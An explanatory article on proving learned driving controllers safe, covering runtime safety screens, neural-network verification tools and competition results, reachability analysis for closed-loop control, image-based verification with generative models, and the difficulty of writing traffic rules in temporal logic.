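# Proving a learned driving controller safe, and testing a check on its actions instead

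## What is a learned driving controller, and what would a proof of its safety say?

A learned driving controller is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path, or directly into commands for the steering and brakes. Engineers train it on data, much of it recordings of people driving, instead of writing its driving rules by hand. Training sets the network's parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to sensor data. Reading these numbers gives an engineer almost no idea what the car will do at an unfamiliar junction.

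Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written requirement in every case the model allows. Chip designers rely on it routinely. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel with a machine-checked guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Nobody has a comparable proof for a learned controller on open roads. The networks are too large for today's verification tools, and "safe" and "the road" are both hard to describe exactly. Some engineers therefore pursue a smaller goal. They leave the network unproved and put a separate component between it and the brakes, which checks each proposed action before the car carries it out. This component can be called a screen, and is also known in the literature as a "safety filter", "shield" or "runtime assurance".

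### One decision, from camera to brake

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind another car at the same speed in the same lane when the lead car's brake lights come on. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the response the following car must make into sensing, planning and acting. Most descriptions of self-driving cars use some version of this division.

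*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a learned controller in which one network does the first two jobs. Its inputs are images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. An encoder compresses each image into at most a few hundred numerical codes (160 for a picture of 448 by 280 pixels). A language model takes in the codes and produces a short written reason for the next manoeuvre, for example that the car ahead is slowing. It then produces a trajectory, which is the car's planned path and speeds over the next few seconds.

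The trajectory has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. For each step, the network produces an acceleration and a curvature, and a simple equation of motion converts these into positions, headings and speeds. For example, ten steps at −3 m/s² slow the car from 20 m/s to 17 m/s in one second. The network does not produce positions directly because NVIDIA's researchers found that training on raw positions picked up too much sensor noise. Conventional low-level controllers then smooth the trajectory and turn it into commands. Actuation is the moment a command reaches the brakes, motor or steering.

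In NVIDIA's road tests of the design, the computation took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 2 metres. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports 160 to 190 milliseconds from pixels to trajectory for a newer model that the company built to run inside the car, or 3.2 to 3.8 metres of travel at the same speed. The car then slows, the cameras record a slightly different scene, and the controller makes its next decision from that scene. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the controller receives next. A small early mistake can therefore lead the car into situations that its training data barely covered.

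### Modules, end-to-end networks and language models

Older self-driving systems split the work among separate modules. One finds the other road users, another predicts where they will go, a planner picks a path and a controller follows it. Any of these modules can be a learned network. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the modular design gives each part a clear objective and lets engineers trace failures. Its weakness is in how the modules work together, because a perception module can score well at detecting objects and still drop a detail that the planner needs.

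An end-to-end system removes those joins by training all its parts together for the final driving task. Early versions, such as PilotNet in 2016, used a single network to turn front-camera images into a steering angle. Newer ones often still produce intermediate outputs, such as a map of occupied space, but the parts that produce them are trained to improve the driving plan. Vision-language-action models, such as the Alpamayo models, are built around a language model, so they can take written instructions and give written reasons along with a trajectory. The boundaries between these types are loose, and Guan and colleagues count vision-language-action models as a branch of end-to-end driving.

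For safety checking, a network's output matters more than what its designers call it. A steering or throttle command is hard to judge on its own because its effect depends on the car's speed. A trajectory gives the car's planned positions, which another program can compare with the road edge and the other cars before the car follows it. Guan and colleagues report that trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end research, partly for this reason.

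The first public model, Alpamayo 1, has about 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA lists 8.2 billion in the language-model backbone and 2.3 billion in the part that generates the trajectory. Its successor from August 2026, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion by NVIDIA's count. NVIDIA offers both as teacher models, whose outputs developers use to train the smaller networks that will usually run in production cars. Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November 2026 for use on board, has 2 billion parameters, which is still far more than any verification tool can handle in full.

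### The parts of a proof

Suppose somebody wanted to prove that the following car in the example is safe. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. A verifier receives a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. It answers yes or no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use nearly the same scheme for AI in general. Folding the system and its environment together, a safety proof for a car needs:

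- a model of the car and its surroundings, meaning a mathematical description of what each can do;
- a specification, the exact written requirement;
- a verification method that establishes the requirement for every case in the model.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, did this for two cars in one lane. Their model gives each car a position, a speed and an acceleration, with limits on how hard it can brake and accelerate. Both cars may do anything within those limits while the gap is large enough. When the gap is too small, the rear car must brake at a stated rate or harder. The specification is that the rear car never passes through the lead car. The proof is machine-checked in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with physical motion.

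The proof turns on where each car would come to rest. Write x₁ and v₁ for the rear car's position and speed, x₂ and v₂ for the lead car's, b for the braking rate the rear car can guarantee and B for the hardest braking the lead car can manage. The condition to preserve, besides the rear car being behind, is

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

The left side is the rear car's stopping point and the right side is the lead car's. For example, if b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car needs 40 metres to stop and the lead car needs 25, so the gap must be at least 15 metres when the rear car starts to brake.

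The proof then proceeds by induction. The condition holds at the start by assumption, and each round of decision and motion preserves it. A rear car braking at b or harder never moves its stopping point forward, and a lead car that cannot brake harder than B never moves its own stopping point back. The rear car may also accelerate, but the model allows this only if there is enough extra gap to cover a full reaction time of acceleration. Whenever the condition holds, the cars have not collided. The proof covers infinitely many combinations of speed, gap and driving style, which no number of test drives could do.

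### The proof stops where the model stops

If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. The gap is 15 metres and the lead car stops in 25, so the rear car has only 40 metres and crashes. The proof is still correct, because it covers only cars that brake at 5 m/s².

In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) jokes about taking a file that contains a verified model of a bouncing ball, renaming it from "bouncing-ball" to "car", and proving it again. Doing this makes no car safer. The model doesn't describe real balls well either, because the version he proves safe assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A proof can show that a controller works within a model, but mathematics alone cannot establish that the model fits the world.

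A proof of a driving controller's safety depends on a model of the world. This dependence is less of a problem for ordinary software, whose proofs refer to a known machine with fixed behaviour, but a car meets weather, potholes and other people. Better modelling will not remove the problem, because any model, according to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), "necessarily deviates from the real system at least to some extent." Dalrymple and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about proofs for AI than most, define the guarantee they want as one that holds with respect to the world model, and they ask that the model err on the side of including too much.

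A model of traffic can also include too much. If it allows any oncoming driver to swerve at any moment, the verifier will report almost every moving car as unsafe. Seshia and colleagues expect that modelling city traffic this way would produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless in practice.

### Proof, testing and the safety case

An engineer can also test the controller by putting the real car on a track, with the real network and tyres, and having the lead car brake hard from a hundred different gaps. The results don't depend on a model of the tyres, but they cover only those hundred runs and, with some statistical assumptions, others like them. Strauss and Mitsch combine proof and testing. The proof covers every situation within a model of physics, and the tests give evidence that the model behaves as it should.

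Testing relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. This is a little too optimistic, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. Dalrymple and colleagues worry instead that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, in which case the conditions of the test would no longer hold.

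A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to make one. The UN's vehicle forum adopted those rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the rules, contrasts a safety case with a single pass mark for performance.

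A proof can be one piece of evidence in it. For the two cars in the example, a manufacturer might offer a proof that the car-following rule prevents collisions in the model, track measurements showing that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and road data on how often the sensors misjudge the gap. People then have to judge whether this evidence, taken together, shows that the car is safe, and they can get that wrong even when the proof has no errors.

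### A broad claim and a narrow one

Here are two things somebody might want to prove about the rear car.

> **Broad claim:** this controller never causes a collision on public roads.

> **Narrow claim:** no action that breaks rule R, given the estimated state, reaches the brakes or steering.

The broad claim is what most people mean by a safe self-driving car. It covers only collisions the car "causes", because no car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in by traffic on every side, which can do nothing to stop another car from driving into it. A proof of the broad claim would need an exact definition of causing a collision, and causation is notoriously hard to formalise. It would also need a model of public roads, and Seshia and colleagues warn that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the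 variables such a model should contain. The model would also have to include the controller itself, with all its billions of parameters.

The narrow claim needs much less. Rule R is whatever the engineers write down, for example "if the estimated gap is below the safe distance, brake at 5 m/s² or harder". The estimated state is the car's own reckoning of positions and speeds, right or wrong. Let s stand for that estimate, u for the action the network proposes, and F(s, u) for the action the screen lets through. The claim is then

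for every s and every u, the action F(s, u) obeys R in state s,

together with the condition that no command can get to the brakes or steering except through F.

The network appears in this statement only as the source of u, and the statement covers every u. The proof therefore concerns F, which can be a short, ordinary program, and doesn't depend on how the network chose its proposal. If the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² towards a braking car, the screen brakes, as it would if the same proposal had been chosen at random. Similarly, a speed governor keeps a lorry under its limit whoever is driving, and we can establish this without knowing how the driver makes decisions.

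Verification researchers have relied on this for years. Platzer describes a monitor that sits between a controller and the actuators and blocks any decision that falls outside a proven model. The method works whether the controller is unverified because it is too complex or because it was produced by machine learning. To show how much work this saves, he cites ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose full decision policy would have taken about half a trillion cases to write out. The researchers who verified it split the policy off and proved a general statement about which advice is safe.

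The narrow claim does not establish that nobody will get hurt. If the sensors put the lead car 40 metres away when it is really 15, the screen may let the car carry on at speed, and the narrow claim remains true even if the cars collide. If R covers only following distance, it does not apply to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If the brakes have faded, the right command will not slow the car enough. To support anything like the broad claim, engineers also have to show that R is a good rule, that the estimates are good enough and that the car carries out its commands, and most of that evidence has to come from measurement. They also have to show that the screen still lets the car drive, because a car that never moves satisfies the narrow claim too.

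## How much of a learned controller can be verified today?

A screen lets engineers leave the network out of the proof. Some researchers instead try to prove properties of the network itself, and their tools have improved a lot over the past decade. The best tools can prove that certain small changes to a photograph will not affect the label a network with 138 million parameters gives it. They can also prove that a car controlled by a neural network keeps a safe distance for five seconds, if the network has about a hundred neurons and receives exact distances and speeds.

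### Bounds on a tiny network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In many of the networks that researchers verify, this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. An engineer could test a thousand values of x, but the values in between would remain unchecked. Bound propagation covers the whole range at once. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2] for y.

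This answer is correct but loose. At least one of the neurons always outputs zero, so y is the absolute value of x, and its true range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval calculation allows this because it ignores that both neurons have the same input, so it cannot show that y stays below 1.5.

Branch-and-bound avoids the problem by splitting the input range into pieces and bounding each piece separately. Here the range can be split at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero and the first outputs x, so y lies in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same range with the neurons' roles swapped. Since y stays below 1.5 in both halves, the proof is complete. If the specification had been that y never exceeds 0.8, splitting could not have proved it, but a search would soon have found a counterexample such as x = 1.

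The leading tools improve on plain intervals by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines, which preserves the connection between neurons that share an input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1, so the tool gets the right upper bound without splitting the range. The bounds are looser in larger networks because gaps between the lines and the neurons' actual outputs carry over from each layer to the next. At x = 0, for example, the first line gives 0.5 but the neuron outputs 0.

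The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from the University of Illinois and several partners. It won the field's yearly competition from 2021 through 2025, as its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. The tool tunes the slopes of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. When that isn't enough, it splits the problem and bounds the pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

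### Up to 2ⁿ cases

In a ReLU network, cutting usually means deciding whether a neuron is on (its sum is positive) or off. Many neurons stay on, or stay off, over the whole input range, so the tool only has to decide the others. Once it has, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to bound exactly.

Each undecided neuron doubles the number of possible combinations, so n of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools rarely have to check them all, because some combinations can't occur and a good bound can rule out a huge group of cases in one step. The tiny network, for example, has four combinations in principle, but its neurons can never both be on, and they are both off only at x = 0.

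Some hard cases can be expected because verifying neural networks is NP-complete. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites for this result the 2017 paper in which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. NP-completeness means that a given counterexample is quick to check, but that a fast method guaranteed to work on every network would also quickly solve many other notoriously hard problems.

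One of these is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has used the connection to test verifiers, turning 100 random formulas into small ReLU networks that each have a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true. Three of the seven tools in the 2025 competition still settled all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, so proofs about many particular networks may still be fast.

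### What the tools have settled

The 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, had 16 benchmarks in its main track and nine in an extended one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. The tool had to prove the property or produce a counterexample. It lost 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it earned for a right one.

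α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main track, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. This sounds better than it is, because 1,080 of the tasks concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. In the extended track it settled 606 of 749, or 81%. The table gives some of its results from both tracks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
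|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | rewording does not change the class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | advice meets set rules over a region of states | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | label survives small pixel changes | 125 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | label survives small pixel changes | 43 of 45 |
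| Image networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | label survives small pixel changes | 129 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | output stays on one side of a given number | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | about 150,000 | label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft networks show how much the tools have improved. Each network has 300 neurons and takes in five numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft. When researchers first posed the verification tasks for these networks, some took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

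Most of the image tasks test for local robustness, which means that the label of a picture stays the same when its pixels vary by a small amount. A proof covers one picture and its near-copies, which are far too numerous to test one by one, but it does not cover the next picture. A camera on a moving car produces a new picture many times a second, and consecutive pictures may differ by more than that small amount.

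The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, and the winner settled every task on it. Some of those tasks change only a single pixel, so most of the neurons stay either on or off for every allowed input, and the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases. The lattice networks reach 67 million parameters but have only two inputs. The vision transformers are tiny by modern standards, with two or three layers each, but transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. All 3,072 of their inputs can also vary at once, though each by only 1/255 of the brightness scale.

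Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer benchmark and removed every picture for which a quick attack found a counterexample or a simple bound gave a proof. The remaining pictures were hard by design, so the 62.5% success rate understates how well the tools would do on ordinary pictures.

The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to driving. The three networks have weights restricted mostly to +1 and −1, a design for computers with limited power, and the best of them recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara, who proposed the benchmark, picked three pictures per network at random and allowed five sizes of pixel change. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 tasks and proved none. The tool worked well here and showed that these networks are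 fragile.

### When the tools are wrong

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. To look for them, the α,β-CROWN team built 50 tasks, each with a hidden counterexample that standard attacks struggle to find. Their own tool found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, found 30 and wrongly reported proofs for 12 other tasks. CORA found none and reported 18 proofs, all of them wrong. Another tool, NNV, includes a faster method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, and 19 of them were wrong when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples.

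Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded slightly differently. Many verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, which no computer in a car does. The difference matters only when an output lies very close to the limit, but it means that even a proof about the network alone depends on a model of the network. The organisers would eventually like to require tools to support their proofs with a record that a separate program can check. The KeYmaera X proof for two cars in one lane already meets that standard.

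### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 tasks. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Good verifiers have evidently become much easier to write. The largest network was still VGG-16. One of the new benchmarks is for a cruise controller and has 50 tasks on a single network.

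Another new benchmark uses networks trained to resist small pixel changes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six of them, with 10,000 pictures per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The verifier did not finish 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or about 5%, and the rate for the worst network was 14%. Ladner and colleagues call this kind of complete verification a growing bottleneck for research on robust networks.

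Training for robustness also reduces accuracy. One of the six networks labels 84% of its test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the tool could prove that the label stays correct when every pixel may shift by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For shifts of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labels only 57% correctly, and 35% provably so. These are the best results available for small pictures with ten possible labels. If a car needed such a proof before trusting its image network, it could not use the network for a large share of what it sees.

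### From one answer to a moving car

All of these tasks concern a single pass through a network, but a car drives in a closed loop, where a series of decisions that each look reasonable can still end in a crash.

Researchers handle this with reachability analysis. They start with a box of possible states, such as a range of gaps and a range of speeds. Bound propagation gives the range of commands the network could issue anywhere in the box. The equations of motion then give a region that contains every state the cars could be in a moment later. This region becomes the starting box for the next step, and so on to the end of the period. Together, the regions contain the reachable set, which is every state the system could enter in that time. If no region contains an unsafe state, the system is safe during that period from every starting point in the original box.

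The regions are always somewhat too large, and the excess carries over from step to step. If each step widened the region by 5% more than it should, the region would be about 11 times too wide after 50 steps and about 39 billion times too wide after 500. Real tools are designed to keep the growth below this, but the compounding explains why they can cover seconds and not hours.

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools of this kind. In its 2026 cruise-control benchmark, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, the controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two. Its output is an acceleration command, which it renews every 0.1 seconds. At the start:

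- the rear car is travelling at 30 to 30.2 m/s (about 108 km/h);
- the lead car is travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s;
- the gap is between 79 and 100 metres.

The lead car then brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the specification requires a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. At 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 52 metres.

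All four tools proved it. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach (a relative of α,β-CROWN) 2.9 seconds and JuliaReach half a second. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, took 0.12 seconds, but it analysed a slightly different system in which the network updates its command continuously instead of ten times a second. Such a change can reverse the result. In a benchmark about balancing a pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller works with periodic updates, and immrax found that it fails with continuous ones.

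The cruise-control scenario is undemanding. A rough calculation with the benchmark's equations shows that a rear car that ignored the lead car and held its speed would also pass. Over the five seconds, the lead car would cover about 139 metres and the rear car 151, so the smallest starting gap would shrink from 79 metres to 67, still well above the required 52. The tools have proved that the network avoids obvious mistakes in this situation, such as accelerating hard. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the network can handle an emergency.

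Strauss and Mitsch's proof for two cars in one lane holds for every speed and every sufficient gap, with no time limit, and allows the lead car to brake as hard as its brakes permit. But it is about a braking rule written by people, while the ARCH-COMP proof is about a trained network and covers only a small fraction of the situations for five seconds.

### Harder cases

The table gives the time each tool took to prove a property in five tasks. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result for that tool.

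| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved | – |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | not proved | – |

In the navigation task, a small robot has to get past an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The researchers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error) and the other, called robust, using whole sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach had to cut the box of starting states into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller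 and only 25 for the robust one. The way engineers train a network can therefore affect how hard it is to verify as much as its size does.

Every tool tried so far has failed on the docking task. One spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds and must stay under a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The motion is simple, and the network has just two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The controller seems to behave well in simulations, but the region CORA computed kept growing until it was too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a curved function of position and speed.

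Another possible reason is that the spacecraft can start very close to the speed limit. In the corner of the starting box closest to the other spacecraft, the limit is about 0.403 m/s, and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396 m/s. With a margin of about 2%, even a slight overestimate of the region crosses the limit. JuliaReach did complete a proof once its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much wider margin.

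Other tasks show the same dependence on the starting box. CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour and 1,024 pieces to verify the quadrotor, a small drone with 12 state variables. JuliaReach verified it only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower. In another benchmark, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds, and its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. CORA verified this task only after its developers shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume.

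Progress on these problems is slow. The 2026 edition reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the returning tools settled almost the same ones as the year before. The main change was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### The distance to a driving network

No controller in ARCH-COMP has more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The cruise controller has roughly 1,800 parameters, so even Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA's small model for onboard use, is about a million times as large. Size alone might not prevent verification, as VGG-16 shows. But language models like the one inside Alpamayo are transformers, and the competition's transformers are already hard to verify at 70,000 parameters.

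The inputs are a bigger obstacle. When a controller takes only five numbers, many situations can be checked by brute force. Checking the cruise controller for all speeds of both cars up to 40 m/s, in steps of 0.2 m/s, and for gaps of up to 200 metres, in bands of 20 metres, would require 400,000 boxes. At CORA's 3.2 seconds per box, that would take about two weeks on one machine. Some boxes would fail because the cars start too close together, but the results would show where the controller is provably safe against this kind of braking.

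The same approach is infeasible with images. A colour image of 448 by 280 pixels contains 376,320 numbers, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁷⁶³²⁰ boxes. Continuing the loop would also require computing what the cameras will record after the car has moved, and no equation of motion exists for pixels. Some researchers therefore use image generators in place of the camera.

Verification also covers only a short time. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 50 in five seconds of driving and 36,000 in an hour. Engineers could avoid following a whole trip step by step if they found a set of safe states that the controller never leaves, such as the states that meet the stopping-distance condition for two cars. Verifiers can already check learned versions of such conditions for small systems with two to six state variables.

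Finally, the benchmark's lead car always brakes at one fixed command and never changes lanes, and there is no third vehicle. The ARCH-COMP task on aircraft collision advice suggests what can happen when another agent has choices. A network tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may follow the advice with any of several accelerations. For one starting rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. With the same network and starting conditions, both found a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst one.

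## Why would a faster verifier not be enough?

A faster verifier would still need an exact question. Suppose one could settle any question about any network in one second, even for billions of parameters and all the steps in an hour of driving. To check whether Alpamayo 2 Edge always brakes for pedestrians, an engineer would still have to specify the set of camera images that contain a pedestrian, the rule the car must follow, and the limits on what everyone else on the road may do. Nobody can write these down for open roads today, and anyone who managed it would have to revise them as the roads changed.

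### Images that contain a pedestrian

When a controller takes in distances and speeds, an engineer can define the inputs that matter with a formula, such as a gap between 79 and 100 metres. But no such formula picks out the images that contain a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be half hidden by a van, wearing a raincoat or pushing a bicycle, and each of these changes thousands of pixel values at once. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a much simpler task, steering an aircraft along a runway. Its images have only 128 pixels, but listing the plausible ones would have meant defining every image that looks like a runway.

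The competition tasks on image networks avoid this problem by starting from one picture and letting each pixel vary slightly. Allowing larger changes doesn't help, because a range wide enough to turn day into night also contains images that no camera could produce, as Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. The verifier would then report failures on pictures the car will never encounter.

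Katz and colleagues instead trained a generative adversarial network to draw the images. In such a network, a generator produces images and another network is trained to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained it on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The generator takes in these two numbers and two more for other differences, such as how visible the centreline dashes are. The generator and controller together form a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command. Verifiers can handle four inputs, and the researchers proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway for every image the generator can produce.

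Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, study a car that starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 m/s, and has to stop before reaching it. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another uses that estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Feiyang Cai and colleagues had earlier built a greyscale image generator for this task and left 38% of the cells undecided. With the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 in 1,043 GPU-hours. The car always stops in time from 6,536 cells and can crash from the other 3,464.

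The controller could not have prevented most of these crashes. A rough calculation from the benchmark's braking limits shows that even full braking from the start would be too late in about 32% of the cells.

This is a complete result for a controller that works from images, but the generator reproduces the camera's images poorly. It gets the average brightness of a scene about right but loses most of the scene's structure. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, it scores 0.449 on images not used in training. Akinwande and colleagues trained a better generator for colour images, which scores 0.823. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. After 550 hours, they had decided 82% of the cells with this generator, and nearly all the others were still queued for analysis.

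A one-second verifier would finish that job almost at once, but it could not show that the generator can produce every image a real camera might. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects generated images to real ones, and they trained and tested their generators only on simulated pictures. Katz and colleagues measure the mismatch by computing the distance from each training picture to the nearest image the generator can produce. But this only compares the generator with pictures already collected, in their case from 200 metres of one simulated runway. To prove that a generator covers every real image of a pedestrian, an engineer would first need a definition of those images, and the generator was built because there wasn't one.

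Other researchers work out the possible images from the scene's geometry. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), this works well for runways and lane markings but poorly in less orderly places.

### Fog, and errors of known size

Ghalan and colleagues model only one kind of variation, the change from clear weather to fog, night or low sun. At 133 points along a simulated city road, they rendered the same view in clear conditions and in fog. A single number s, between 0 and 1, then blends the two pictures:

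image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear).

The verifier bounds how far fog can pull the steering off course, on average along the road, across all values of the fog strength s. For a small steering network trained only in clear weather, the drift was 0.69 times the permitted amount in full fog but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. For low sun, it was 0.37 times the permitted amount at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. An engineer who checked only the two end points would have missed both failures.

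The method depends on how well a blend of two pictures imitates thin fog. The researchers first tried a standard physical formula for fog. Its pictures resembled the simulator's quite closely, but the network reacted far more strongly to them, so pictures that look alike to a person can evidently lead to different steering. The calculation also didn't match the driving in full fog, where the computed drift was within the limit but the car left its lane on every lap. The larger drift computed at s = 0.41 can't explain this, because nobody drove the car in fog of that strength.

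Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and his colleagues avoid describing images, as Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. They start from a controller that would be safe if its perception were perfect, and work out how large the perception errors can get before the controller stops being safe. The result is a "perception contract", a range within which the errors must stay. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit.

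The proof then covers the controller, while the evidence that the network satisfies the contract is statistical. This seems the most practical approach for errors such as a distance estimate that is off by two metres. It is harder to apply when the network misses a pedestrian, because that error has no obvious size.

### Traffic law as a formula

With the images settled, the engineer would still need a rule for the verifier to check. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) review the attempts to write traffic rules in logic in their survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*. Most of the richer attempts use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of these are G, "at all times", and U, "until". One of the survey's examples is, in words:

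G (pedestrian on the road → (slow down U pedestrian on the pavement)).

Even a fast verifier can prove that a controller follows a faulty rule. For example, this rule looks reasonable but has two faults: "At all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the pavement." In standard temporal logic, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens, so if the pedestrian stops in the middle of the road and stays there, the car has broken the rule whatever it does. The rule also requires a car that has already stopped to keep slowing down. An engineer can repair both faults, but someone has to notice them first.

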